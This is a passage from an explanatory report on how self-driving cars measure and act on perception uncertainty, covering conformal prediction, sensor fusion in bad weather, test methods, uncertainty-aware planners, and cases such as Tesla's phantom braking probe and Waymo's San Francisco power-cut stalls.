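When only the mix of conditions changes, developers can reweight the held-out calibration cases. Suppose fog accounts for 5% of the calibration data but 20% of driving in a new city. Each foggy case should count four times as much as before, and each clear one about 0.84 times as much. Reweighting cannot correct for fog if the calibration data contain no foggy cases.

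*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the guarantee to any change whose weights belong to a family the developer chose in advance. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) handles a new, unmeasured mix of known environments. In a test with 26 domains, the standard method fell below the target coverage in some mixes, while three adaptive versions maintained it. A separate method designed for the worst domain also maintained coverage but far exceeded the target. Such caution produces larger prediction sets, which give the planner less information.

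Another approach updates the threshold while the system runs. The sets grow a little after each error and shrink slightly after each success, so the long-run error rate approaches the target even if conditions keep changing. This requires prompt feedback. A car can compare a three-second path forecast with what happened three seconds later, but it rarely gets feedback on whether an object it passed was really a plastic bag. The car also has to make some errors in new conditions before the sets grow, and a long-run average doesn't limit errors during the first minutes of a snowstorm.

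### Objects that get no confidence at all

A detector assigns confidence only to the objects it reports, so expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't account for the objects it misses. If a detector reports six of ten pedestrians, all correctly and with a confidence of 1.0, its ECE is zero. Temperature scaling and ensemble averaging can't correct confidence scores for the other four, because the detector gave those pedestrians no scores. Checks on predicted variance also leave out missed objects, because developers can measure a position error only where a detection matches a real object.

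In Hammam's tests on the Lost and Found images, the best version of the network detected only 35.8% of the unfamiliar objects, though this was twice the share that an ordinary network found. In one image, the ordinary network failed to outline either of two boxes on the road and showed little or no uncertainty where they stood.

Hess proposes evaluating a detector's output as a probability distribution over sets of objects. The distribution covers the number of objects as well as their classes and positions, so the evaluation can penalise a missed pedestrian as well as a misplaced one. An occupancy network allows another check because it gives every cell a probability of being occupied, including cells where no detector reports an object. Developers can test whether about 1% of the cells given a probability of 0.01 are occupied.

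Developers can also apply the conformal idea to missed objects, in a method called conformal risk control. A detector usually discards candidates below some confidence threshold, and lowering it leads to fewer misses and more false alarms. The developer takes n held-out scenes with every object labelled, calculates the average share of objects missed, R, at each threshold, and accepts a threshold only if

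(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

The added 1 allows for a new scene in which the detector misses everything. With 99 scenes and a target of 10%, R can be at most 9.1%. The expected share of objects missed in a new scene is then no more than 10%, provided the scene is exchangeable with the others. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* notes that nobody had yet applied the versions of this method designed for changed conditions to a detector's confidence threshold in bad weather. Lowering the threshold also can't recover an object if the detector never generated a candidate for it.

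#### Recognising degraded input

An empty list of detections can also mean that the image is badly degraded, which is the concern in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's cameras. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, 2026) built a monitor that assesses the image without using the detections. They added a small branch to an existing detector and trained it on images they had degraded with blur, noise, compression and similar effects. The branch learned to produce similar outputs for different scenes with the same degradation, and dissimilar outputs when the degradations differed.

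While the system runs, the monitor measures how far the output for each new image is from the average output for clean images, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Developers use clean images to set the threshold according to how many false alarms they can accept, so they don't need recordings of failures.

For the most severely degraded images, the monitor scored a randomly chosen degraded image higher than a randomly chosen clean one 97% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the best result using the detector's own confidence was 78%. The gap was larger for mild degradation, where the monitor reached 89% and no uncertainty measure taken from the detections exceeded 55%. The monitor also did well on KITTI's street scenes without further training.

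Real weather was harder, with results ranging from 64% to 91% across several sets of recordings with heavy rain, heavy snow or dense fog. Adding artificial weather to the training images raised the range to 72–97%, but heavy snow in one set was still the most difficult condition.

Becker and colleagues don't claim that the monitor predicts the detector's mistakes. It would raise an alarm for a blurred image even if the detector found every pedestrian, and it would raise none for a sharp, well-lit image in which the detector missed a person.

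## Tests with fog, glare and failing sensors

When a camera misses a person, lidar or radar may still detect them, unless the same conditions have made those sensors fail too. Weather, light and dirt affect the three sensors differently.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Distant objects lose contrast | Echoes weaken, and droplets cause false ones | Little effect |
| Heavy rain | Drops on the lens blur or hide parts of the image | Echoes weaken, and stray points appear | Some signal loss and clutter |
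| Low sun | Bright areas wash out | Slight extra noise | No effect |
| Darkness | Images become noisy or blurred | No effect | No effect |
| Dirt or snow on the sensor | Blocks part or all of the view | Blocks the pulses | Weakens the signal if the layer is thick or wet |

In uniform fog, an object at distance d keeps a fraction e^(−βd) of its normal contrast, where β is higher in denser fog. Lidar light crosses the fog twice, so its echo falls to e^(−2βd) of its usual strength. If β is 0.02 per metre, which means visibility of about 150 metres, a person 60 metres away keeps 30% of their contrast but returns only 9% of the usual echo. Which sensor fails to detect the person first depends on how much signal each one needs.

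*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists faults unrelated to weather, such as frozen frames, delayed data and calibration errors (errors in the recorded position or angle of a sensor). If a camera has turned by one degree, the system places a person 60 metres away about a metre to one side of their true position. The image still looks normal, so a monitor that checks image quality would not raise an alarm.

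### Combining the sensors

Fusion combines data from several sensors. Early fusion joins the raw measurements, for example by giving each lidar point the colour of the matching pixel. Middle fusion uses a separate network to turn each sensor's data into features, then combines the features on a shared map of the road seen from above. Late fusion merges the finished lists of objects from each sensor.

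Early fusion keeps the most information but depends heavily on accurate calibration. Late fusion makes it easier to leave out a broken sensor, but it may miss a person whose traces in the camera image and the lidar data are each too faint to detect separately, even if combining them would have revealed the person.

The system also has to decide how much weight to give each sensor. Suppose a camera in fog puts a car 50 metres away with a typical error of 4 metres, and radar puts it at 60 metres with a typical error of 1 metre. Equal weights give 55 metres. Weighting each estimate by 1/σ², where σ is the typical error, gives 59.4 metres. But if the camera software still reports its clear-weather error of 0.5 metres, the same rule gives 52 metres, which is worse than equal weights if the radar is right. Weights that adapt to the input help only if each sensor's reported uncertainty is roughly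 correct.

### How a shared cause undermines redundancy

If two sensors each miss 1 object in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same object 1 time in a million. Now suppose that a shared cause, such as snow covering the front of the car, blinds both of them for 1 object in 10,000. If each sensor's total miss rate stays the same, the joint rate is

0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.0009² ≈ 0.000101

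This is about a hundred times what the rate would be if the two sensors' misses were independent, even though each sensor's own miss rate is unchanged. Adding a third sensor that the snow also blinds would barely change the result, but adding one that the snow doesn't affect, with an independent miss rate of 1 in 1,000, would lower the joint rate to about 1 in 10 million.

The shared cause doesn't have to blind both sensors completely. Suppose 1% of objects appear in fog. Each sensor misses 5% of the objects in fog and about 1 in 2,000 of those in clear air, so its overall miss rate is still about 1 in 1,000. Even if the sensors' misses are independent within each kind of weather, both sensors now miss about 25 objects in a million.

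Assuming that sensors fail independently is attractive partly because it reduces the testing needed. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3,000 objects without a miss to support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 for one sensor, but 3 million to support a joint miss rate of 1 in a million without assuming independence. A smaller test can at least catch large shared causes of failure. If a shared cause blinds both sensors for 1 object in 10,000, a test with 30,000 independent objects has a 95% chance of including a case, provided the test conditions are as varied as those on the road.

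Using different kinds of sensors reduces the effect of shared causes of perception errors but can't eliminate it, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). The software can also introduce shared errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) warns against assuming that neural networks make independent errors, even if they use different data. Its findings don't directly apply to combinations of camera, lidar and radar.

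### Simulated damage

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST ran five camera-based detectors on images from a simulated car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. They combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, for a total of 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather and altered signs.

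The detectors' average confidence had to reach 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and not drop below 0.75 after that. Fog and low light were the most damaging weather settings, but a parked ambulance that hid part of the sign caused a failure even in clear weather. Confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance and didn't pass 0.75 until the car was within about 13.5 metres. With the same ambulance at night in heavy rain, confidence passed 0.75 at about 12.5 metres, so the ambulance accounted for most of the delay.

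The test is too lenient about rain because Vassilev and colleagues used the dry stopping distance throughout, although their own formula gives about 51 metres for wet asphalt. The test also provides little evidence about glare, because the scenario labelled severe glare puts the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, a setting the study elsewhere describes as night.

The team then made two real drives towards a sign that a person was partly blocking. At 10 mph, average confidence was high from about 28 metres, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered by 7 metres. A car could have ignored this drop if it stored the sign after detecting it, as three of the four commercial cars in the earlier sign tests did. Storing the sign would not have helped at 25 mph, because average confidence was still zero at the 19-metre stopping distance.

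On the faster drive, all five detectors missed the sign, so comparing their outputs did not reveal the mistake. The outputs matched partly because the scoring counted any confidence below 0.2 as zero.

#### Weights that respond to damage

Other simulated tests damage recorded data and measure how well fusion copes. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRUISE*, tested a fusion system of that name, which has no connection to the robotaxi company. It compares each sensor's features with stored examples from training, and a vision-language model refines the result into a map of unreliable regions. The system suppresses those regions, then gives each sensor i an overall weight:

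wᵢ = (exp(−Qᵢ) + 0.5V) / Σⱼ (exp(−Qⱼ) + 0.5V)

Q is a sensor's uncertainty, from 0 to 1, and V is the variance of the sensors' uncertainties. If the camera's uncertainty is 0.9, lidar's 0.2 and radar's 0.1, their weights are 0.20, 0.38 and 0.42. The formula reduces a failed sensor's weight only mildly. Even if the camera's uncertainty were 1 and the other two sensors' were 0, the camera would keep a weight of 0.18. The system therefore relies on the earlier suppression step to remove most of the bad data.

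On recordings with artificial blur, wrong exposure or lidar noise, CRUISE had an average precision (AP) of 65.9%, compared with 64.0% for the best of four other ways of estimating uncertainty. On undamaged recordings, it had the highest average of the fusion systems tested, at 68.4%. The paper elsewhere gives 73.4% for what appears to be the same average, so the size of the overall gain is uncertain. But on the rainy drives among the undamaged recordings, CRUISE scored 44.2%, slightly below two systems without uncertainty estimates, the better of which scored 45.0%.

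CRUISE took 0.64 to 0.70 seconds per frame on a single graphics card. A car at 15 metres per second travels about 10 metres in that time. Only 0.01 to 0.02 seconds of the delay came from the vision-language model, so removing it would not make the system fast enough for emergency braking.

Radar can also replace lidar. In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*, Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues (2026) studied vehicles that share sensor data, and used a physical model to simulate how fog and rain degrade lidar. They report substantial improvements when they replaced the degraded lidar with 4D radar, which measures height as well as distance, direction and speed.

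#### What the simulations leave out

Researchers can compare the same scene with and without fog by adding artificial fog to sensor data, but it may not resemble real fog. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) adds snow and rain to camera images with an image-editing library, and fog to lidar data with a separate method. Tests that corrupt data from one sensor at a time show whether fusion can rely on the other sensors, but not how often a real storm would impair several at once.

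Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reported that a simulator good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception, because simulated materials, reflections and sensors behave differently from real ones. Many benchmarks also run offline on recorded data, so they miss effects that develop as a car drives. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) therefore applied camera and lidar disturbances to datasets, test hardware and a real car while it was driving.

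### Artificial rain on a test track

A test track exposes real sensors to real water, but the rain may differ from the setting on the machine. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements at a German facility where a setting of 50 millimetres an hour produced 31.2 on average. At a French facility, a setting of 175 produced 139. A company that tested its cars at the German setting could wrongly conclude that they cope with rain 60% heavier than the average in the test.

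Rain's effect on the sensors depends on the size and speed of the drops as well as the amount of water. In one experiment that Xia and colleagues describe, lidar returned fewer points from a target as the rain increased, but the number rose somewhat at 120 millimetres an hour. This happened because the facility had used different nozzles, which changed the drops and their distribution.

Xia and colleagues measured the rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and found that it varied between them. They propose describing a test by the rain along the sensor's path and checking the lidar's response against recordings from natural rain. Without such checks, two companies that both report a pass at 50 millimetres an hour may have run quite different tests.

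### Real weather

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, used K-Radar, a collection of real drives in clear weather, fog, rain, sleet and snow. They sorted its 58 recordings by how much the camera could see. The view was clear in 21, partly blocked by weather in 28, and entirely blocked in nine. They then added a camera to two existing detectors, L4DR and 3D-LRF, that combine lidar and 4D radar.

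Their system estimates how reliable each part of the camera image is. During training, it compares camera features with lidar and radar features from the same place, and learns to expect a match in clear images and a mismatch in blocked ones. A small network then learns to predict this reliability, R, from the camera alone. While the car drives, the system multiplies each camera feature by

0.2 + 0.8R

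so a feature with a reliability of zero keeps a fifth of its strength. The table gives AP for detecting cars, where a detection counts if its outline, seen from above, overlaps the real car's by at least half.

| Detector | Sensors | Clear view | Partly blocked | Fully blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR | Lidar and radar | 77.0% | 78.4% | 59.0% |
| L4DR | With camera | 80.2% | 78.1% | 55.6% |
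| L4DR | With camera and reliability estimate | 80.4% | 82.1% | 59.0% |
| 3D-LRF | Lidar and radar | 68.8% | 73.0% | 38.8% |
| 3D-LRF | With camera | 70.4% | 65.5% | 30.8% |
| 3D-LRF | With camera and reliability estimate | 72.2% | 74.5% | 38.4% |

Adding a camera without the reliability estimate helped both detectors when the view was clear and harmed both when it was blocked. With the estimate, the camera also helped in partly blocked views and did almost no harm in fully blocked ones.

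The network needed explicit training to recognize blocked images. When Park and colleagues let it learn the weights only from detection errors, L4DR's overall AP fell from 78.6% to 76.4%. Comparing the sensors during training raised AP to 80.2%, and allowing for small calibration errors in that comparison raised it to 82.0%.

The recordings show different roads and traffic, and some are easier than others, so the columns don't show that a partly blocked view is better than a clear one. Comparisons between types of weather have the same problem. L4DR without a camera had an AP of 89.7% in fog and 76.8% in normal weather, but fog is unlikely to have improved the lidar. Two systems can be compared fairly on real recordings of the same fog, but such recordings don't reliably measure how much harm the fog did.

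The results also cover only cars. A pedestrian returns fewer lidar points and may disappear sooner. The system estimates reliability only for the camera, so it has no equivalent protection when snow covers the lidar.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla's case for using only cameras starts with cost and scale. Adding $500 of sensors to each of the 1.3 million vehicles with its self-driving software would have cost $650 million. Adding $10,000 of sensors to each car in a robotaxi fleet like Waymo's, with about 4,000 cars, would cost only $40 million. A large fleet of cheap cars also provides more examples of rare events, which can reduce epistemic uncertainty.

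Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also argued that extra sensors make a car less safe, because the system must decide which one to trust when they disagree. This is a real difficulty. Suppose camera and lidar each miss 1 object in 1,000, independently, and each reports one false object an hour. If the car responds to either sensor, it misses 1 object in a million but reacts to two false objects an hour. If it responds only when both report an object, it reacts to almost no false objects but misses about 2 real ones in 1,000, twice as many as with the camera alone.

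Waymo and other companies that use several sensor types argue that each type compensates for the others' weaknesses. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, argues that camera and lidar errors are nearly independent even in bad weather. In fog or snow, a camera might miss an object, while lidar would be more likely to report a false one because particles in the air reflect its light. This argument is only partly right, because Park and colleagues point out that severe weather can leave lidar and radar with few or no points on a real car.

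*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated* (2020) proposes two separate systems, one with cameras and the other with radar and lidar, each able to drive the car safely if the other fails. It treats missed objects as the main danger, on the grounds that braking for an object that isn't there causes no crash if the drivers behind keep a safe distance. Drivers don't always keep that distance, as the 25 rear-end collisions with Uber's test cars show.

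The K-Radar results support Musk's premise but not his conclusion. A blocked camera made a lidar and radar detector worse, which shows that a bad sensor can spoil a good one. But the reliability estimate removed nearly all the harm, and the camera remained useful when its view was clear. In the same tests, adding lidar to one camera and radar detector raised AP from 41.5% to 66.4%.

These experiments don't show how a camera-only system trained on Tesla's data would compare. Park and colleagues trained on about 17,500 frames, and more data might narrow the gap considerably. But more training can't restore detail the camera failed to record, which matters for Tesla's claim to have solved glare. Software can recover a lot from a badly lit image if the raw pixel values still differ, but not once strong light has pushed neighbouring pixels to their maximum. Another camera might have a better view,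 though two cameras facing the same low sun can fail for the same reason. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility, including glare, is still open.

Average precision isn't enough to judge safety either, because a missed car 70 metres away in another lane counts as much as one directly ahead. It would be more useful to measure how often lidar or radar detects a person in the car's path before the cameras do, and whether the earlier detection leaves enough time to brake. Waymo could measure this in its own recordings, using close-range detections to confirm that a person was there, but the result would depend on how good Waymo's camera software is.

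## Driving studies of what a car should do when unsure

A monitor that recognises a foggy image is useful only if its warnings make the car drive better. Researchers can check this with a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it senses next. An open-loop test puts the car back in its recorded position at every step, so one bad decision can't lead to another.

### How a planner can use uncertainty

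A planner can weigh several possible futures by extending the expected-cost calculation for the plastic bag to whole paths. Suppose a cyclist ahead may ride straight on or swerve around a parked van. Until the car can tell which, its next action has to be acceptable in both cases. It might slow slightly, then pass if the cyclist rides straight on or stay behind if the cyclist swerves. Shah and colleagues built a planner that works this way, with one first action shared by all the predicted futures and separate later actions for each.

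A planner can also widen its safety margins. Chen and colleagues enlarge each obstacle by a distance r, chosen so that the error in the obstacle's position stays below r in both horizontal directions with a set probability. If the typical error is 0.5 metres in each direction, r is 1.1 metres for a probability of 95%, 1.4 metres for 99% and 2.0 metres for 99.99%. A car 2 metres wide passing midway between two parked vans 5 metres apart has 1.5 metres to spare on each side. It can get through with the 99% margin, but the planner finds no path with the 99.99% margin.

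A third approach limits the chance of collision. Shah and colleagues' planner draws an ellipse around each vehicle's predicted position that contains its true position with probability p. The ellipse is the set of positions y for which

(y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ) ≤ −2 ln(1 − p)

where μ is the predicted position and Σ describes how uncertain it is in each direction. For p = 0.99, the ellipse extends about three typical errors from the centre. The planner adds room for the size of both vehicles and keeps the car out of the resulting area.

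This limit applies to each vehicle at each time step, so small risks can add up. With five vehicles and ten steps, fifty risks of 1% could total 50%. The real total is usually much lower, partly because a vehicle outside its ellipse may be on the side away from the car. The planner also applies the limit to every predicted future, so a 1% likely turn closes off as much road as a 50% likely one.

Planning for the worst case ignores how likely each outcome is. A car travelling at 10 metres per second reaches a person 40 metres ahead in four seconds. Someone running at 3 metres per second can cover 12 metres in that time, so anyone standing within 12 metres of the lane could be in front of the car when it arrives. On a busy street, no path is clear in every case. Slowing down doesn't create a clear path, because it gives people more time to step out.

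Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. It is less severe if the planner only has to make sure that the car can always stop in time. But someone standing a metre from the car's path could still step into it within a third of a second, before even a car at walking pace could react and stop. Designers therefore plan for the worst credible case, and exclude behaviour such as a waiting adult sprinting into the road. Deciding which behaviour is credible is much like setting a probability threshold, although nobody has stated the probability.

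### Better forecasts on nuPlan

Shah and colleagues tested their planner on nuPlan, a benchmark that starts from recorded traffic and then simulates vehicles that react to the car. They compared three ways of forecasting other road users' movements, including Trajectron++ and a method that assumed everything keeps its present velocity. Trajectron++ is similar to HAICU but can't take in class probabilities, which nuPlan doesn't supply anyway. The researchers tested forecasts reaching 3 and 8 seconds ahead.

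| Forecasts from | Driving score, 3 s | Driving score, 8 s | Progress compared with a human driver, 8 s | Time to collision, 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 1.2 s |
| HAICU | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 2.5 s |
| Constant velocity | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 1.7 s |

HAICU clearly beat Trajectron++ over 8 seconds, but its lead over constant velocity could be due to chance, since both scores have a standard error of 0.04.

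HAICU's individual forecasts were the least accurate of the three over 8 seconds. The best of five forecasts averaged 5.7 metres from the true path, compared with 3.9 metres for constant velocity. But HAICU gave the true path more probability, and this planner uses the whole distribution. Shah and colleagues attribute the better driving to better calibration. Their calibration measure doesn't support that explanation very well, because HAICU and Trajectron++ both had an error of 0.13 over 8 seconds.

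The constant-velocity forecasts always had a stated typical error of about 14 centimetres, even 8 seconds ahead. A planner using such overconfident forecasts still scored 0.72, so the benchmark apparently doesn't penalise overconfidence much. One likely reason is that many vehicles in nuPlan keep a nearly constant velocity. The planner also replaces its forecasts at every step, before the most distant ones matter.

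The researchers then changed the stated uncertainty without changing the forecasts. When they made HAICU's distributions about 2.2 times as wide, the driving score fell from 0.73 to 0.64. Halving their width raised progress from 0.60 to 0.70 but cut the time to collision from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. The driving score rose to 0.76, an increase within the margin of error. Whether the narrower distributions helped therefore depends on how much weight progress gets relative to time to collision.

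### Slowing down when a classifier is unsure

A much simpler approach is to reduce speed as uncertainty rises. In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) tried this on a student racing car that follows a track marked by cones. A network classifies the track ahead as straight or as an easy, medium or hard turn to either side. It can assign belief to a set of classes, such as "medium or hard left", without splitting that belief between them. It classified 75.5% of 184 test images correctly, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary network and 56.5% for a Bayesian one.

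The car's speed depends on the entropy of the network's output. Below 2.2 bits, the car keeps the speed its planner requested. As entropy rises, the software cuts the speed to 90%, 80% and then 60%, and at 2.6 bits it cuts the throttle entirely.

These thresholds are surprisingly high. Entropy can't exceed 2.81 bits with seven classes, and an even split between four or five of them gives about 2.2 bits. When the network misclassified hard right turns as easy left turns, its average entropy was 2.31 bits, which would slow the car by only 20%.

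On a regular track, the car kept its speed on straights and gentle curves, then slowed in tighter or more ambiguous sections, at times almost to a stop. With fallen and randomly placed cones, it slowed for much of the run. The speed records show that the mechanism worked, but Manchingal and colleagues didn't report crashes or compare lap times. A car that always drove a little slower would be a useful comparison, because it might have been just as safe without needing an uncertainty estimate.

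#### Where the doubt lies

*Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) did count collisions, but its vehicle was a simulated lunar rover. The rover's path contained astronauts and human-made objects, such as ladders, that were absent from its perception network's training images. One monitor estimated the probability that the network had classified the whole image correctly. Another hid each region of the image in turn, used a second network to fill in the gap, and treated the region as unfamiliar if the result was a poor match.

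The rover responded to low scores either by backing up and turning away or by choosing a path that avoided unfamiliar regions. Each version made 50 runs.

| Doubt measured for | Response | Reached goal in time | Collided at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 62% | 70% |
| Whole image | Turn away | 10% | 4% |
| Regions | Turn away | 90% | 10% |
| Regions | Choose another path | 88% | 8% |
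| Both | Turn away | 88% | 2% |
| Both | Choose another path | 100% | 4% |

With only the whole-image score, the rover almost never collided but ran out of time in 90% of runs. The score showed that something was unfamiliar but not where it was, so the rover kept backing away. Region scores let it drive around the unfamiliar object. This test is better evidence than the racing test because it shows both the benefit and the drawback of caution. However, the difference between 2% and 4% is only one collision, and backing up is much easier on the moon than in traffic.

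Some of the remaining collisions happened because the rover had no visual memory. It hit obstacles that had left its camera's narrow view.

### Which perception errors change the plan

As an alternative to metrics such as average precision, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed measuring how much a detector's errors change the car's plan. They trained a planner that takes a list of objects and estimates where the car will be at several future moments. The evaluation runs this planner twice, once with the correct objects and once with the detector's. The score adds up the difference between the two results:

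PKL = Σₜ Σₓ p(x, t | correct) × ln [p(x, t | correct) / p(x, t | detected)]

Here p(x, t) is the probability that the car is at position x at time t. PKL stands for planning KL-divergence, after the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

As a simplified example, suppose the planner can only brake or drive on. With the correct objects, it gives braking a probability of 0.9, but the detector misses a pedestrian and the probability drops to 0.1. The score is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or 1.76. If the detector instead misses someone on the far pavement and the probability of braking changes only from 0.10 to 0.08, the score is about 0.003.

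PKL measures how much a detection error changes the plan, not how much harm it could cause. If a detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, and the probability of braking rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the score is again 1.76. Missing a real pedestrian is far worse, so a developer still has to account for the consequences. The score also depends on the planner. If the planner ignores cyclists, the detector gets no penalty for missing them.

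PKL needs a recording with the correct objects labelled. Chen and colleagues' system, which calls a larger vision-language model only when the answer is likely to improve the plan, applies a similar idea while the car is driving. Its first plan assumes a cautious version of the scene and has a planning cost J₀, which reflects how far and how sharply the car has to depart from its intended path. If J is the cost of a plan for another plausible arrangement of the obstacles, the expected gain is the average of

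(J₀ − J) / J₀

If J₀ is 10, and there is a 70% chance that the true positions would allow a plan costing 6 and a 30% chance that they would allow no improvement, the expected gain is 0.28. Even when the gain justifies a call, the system makes it only if the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle. The car follows its own plan in the meantime.

A version of the scene that requires a more difficult plan reduces the gain. The formula therefore finds needless caution well, but it can make the system less likely to ask for help when the scene might be more dangerous than it assumed. This is acceptable only if the first plan is already cautious enough.

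#### Results in the CARLA simulator

Chen and colleagues placed four unfamiliar objects, such as traffic cones and a bin, on a 110-metre route in the driving simulator CARLA. A car that never called the larger model took 25.9 seconds on average. Calling the model every 5 seconds reduced this to 24.1 seconds with four calls, while using the expected gain to decide when to call reduced it to 22.4 seconds with two.

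At a crossroads with an unfamiliar moving truck and a doghouse, the car that relied on its own perception always failed because it treated both as obstacles and found no feasible way through the turn. The car that asked for help on a schedule got through but stayed behind the truck, and finished in 23.4 seconds. The car that used the expected gain to decide when to ask for help asked again while following the truck, then overtook it and finished in 17.3 seconds.

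The advantage depended on the scene. In a slower test with one unfamiliar object, scheduled calls were slightly faster (44.0 seconds versus 44.9). With two objects, using the expected gain was about 2 seconds faster and led to more successful runs.

The system can query the larger model only about objects it detects as unfamiliar. In a separate perception test, the car's detector correctly flagged 61% of objects from classes it had not been trained on. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the larger model's answers were reliable if they arrived in time.

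### Slow down, stop, pull over or ask

Slowing down is usually the least disruptive response, but it doesn't suit every hazard, as Waymo's flooded-road recall showed. Stopping in the lane is sensible when it is unclear what is beside or under the car, as after the Cruise collision, but it can block the road and expose the car to traffic from behind.

Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to perceive the roadside well enough to get there. Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian while pulling over, and Waymo's car hit the utility pole while doing the same. A car may be least able to pull over safely when it needs to stop because its camera perception is uncertain.

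Asking a person is most useful when the car has detected everything relevant but can't work out what it means. The person's answer may be wrong, as it was for the school bus in Austin. The car also has to wait somewhere for the answer, so it must always combine remote assistance with one of the other actions.

#### Tesla's unexpected braking

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 complaints of sudden braking, with no crashes reported, according to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). (NHTSA's closing document gives 314 complaints for the same date.) Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with no vehicle in front, according to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026). The braking happened while they were using cruise control, Autopilot or FSD, not when the separate automatic emergency braking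 system activated.

NHTSA closed the investigation on July 2, 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. By then it covered 695,000 vehicles, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Reported incidents had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three so far in 2026, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026). NHTSA thought Tesla's early 2022 software updates had worked and the braking had generally not created a significant risk of rear-end collisions.

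Simple arithmetic helps explain that judgement. Suppose a car at 65 mph brakes, and the driver following one second (29 metres) behind starts braking equally hard 1.5 seconds later. The gap between them shrinks by 1.5 seconds multiplied by the drop in speed. If both cars slow by 20 mph, the gap shrinks by about 13 metres, which is safe. Stopping completely would take 44 metres, more than the gap, so the second car hits the first.

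The fall in complaints is good evidence that needless braking became less common, though some owners may have stopped reporting it. Tesla's software may have got better at recognising empty road, or it may just have become less likely to brake for anything, which would also make the car slower to react to a real obstacle. To tell which, NHTSA would need to know how often the cars braked too late as well as how often they braked for nothing.

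#### Dark signals in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that the answers were delayed, which added to congestion.

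*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Stanford CIS, the university's centre for internet law, says some robotaxis were blocking others. It adds that remote staff may struggle to clear such a jam if they treat each car independently, because they may have to move some cars before others can leave.

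Suppose remote staff can answer 20 questions a minute and normally receive five. If a power cut raises the number they receive to 30 a minute, then after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes for an answer. Each car's request may be reasonable, but staff can't keep up if too many cars become unsure at the same time. Here the power cut is a shared cause of doubt, much as snow can blind two sensors at once.

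Waymo paused its service and told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. It said the confirmation requests dated from its early deployment and no longer suited the size of its fleet. Its remedy was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the signals were out. This is a sensible use of scene context, because a single dark signal might be a fault in the light or in the car's perception, and a known power cut makes it much more likely that the light really is off.

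The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could often handle a dark signal, but we can't tell how often they got stuck because Waymo didn't report how many requests its staff received or how long the cars waited.

### What simulators assume about traffic and sensors

The other drivers in a simulator are models too. An aggressive planner will look safe if they always brake when the car cuts in, while a cautious planner may get stuck at a junction if they never make room as real drivers would have. The good results for constant-velocity forecasts on nuPlan suggest that its traffic is relatively predictable, so the benchmark may understate the value of good uncertainty estimates.

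Simulated perception can also be unrealistically free of errors and delays. Chen and colleagues left partly hidden objects out of the images for their detector and added no sensing delay to the driving tests. At their test speed of 6 metres per second, a car would travel 1.2 metres during a 0.2-second delay before it could respond. To test class uncertainty on nuPlan, researchers would first have to add a perception system that produces it.

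Adding random noise to simulated perception is easy but can give misleading results. If the simulator draws a new error for every frame, a tracker can average out most of the errors within a second. Real errors often last longer, like the wrong labels in Lyft's recordings that majority voting couldn't correct. Developers can measure how long errors last in recorded drives and reproduce that in the simulator, but only for the kinds of error they have already found.

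Simulations of a single car also would not have shown what happened in San Francisco. Chen and colleagues propose ranking requests from several cars by expected gain and response time, but their driving tests used one car. A realistic test would need hundreds of cars on the same streets, all waiting for the same remote staff.

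## Tests of driving models that interpret scenes in words

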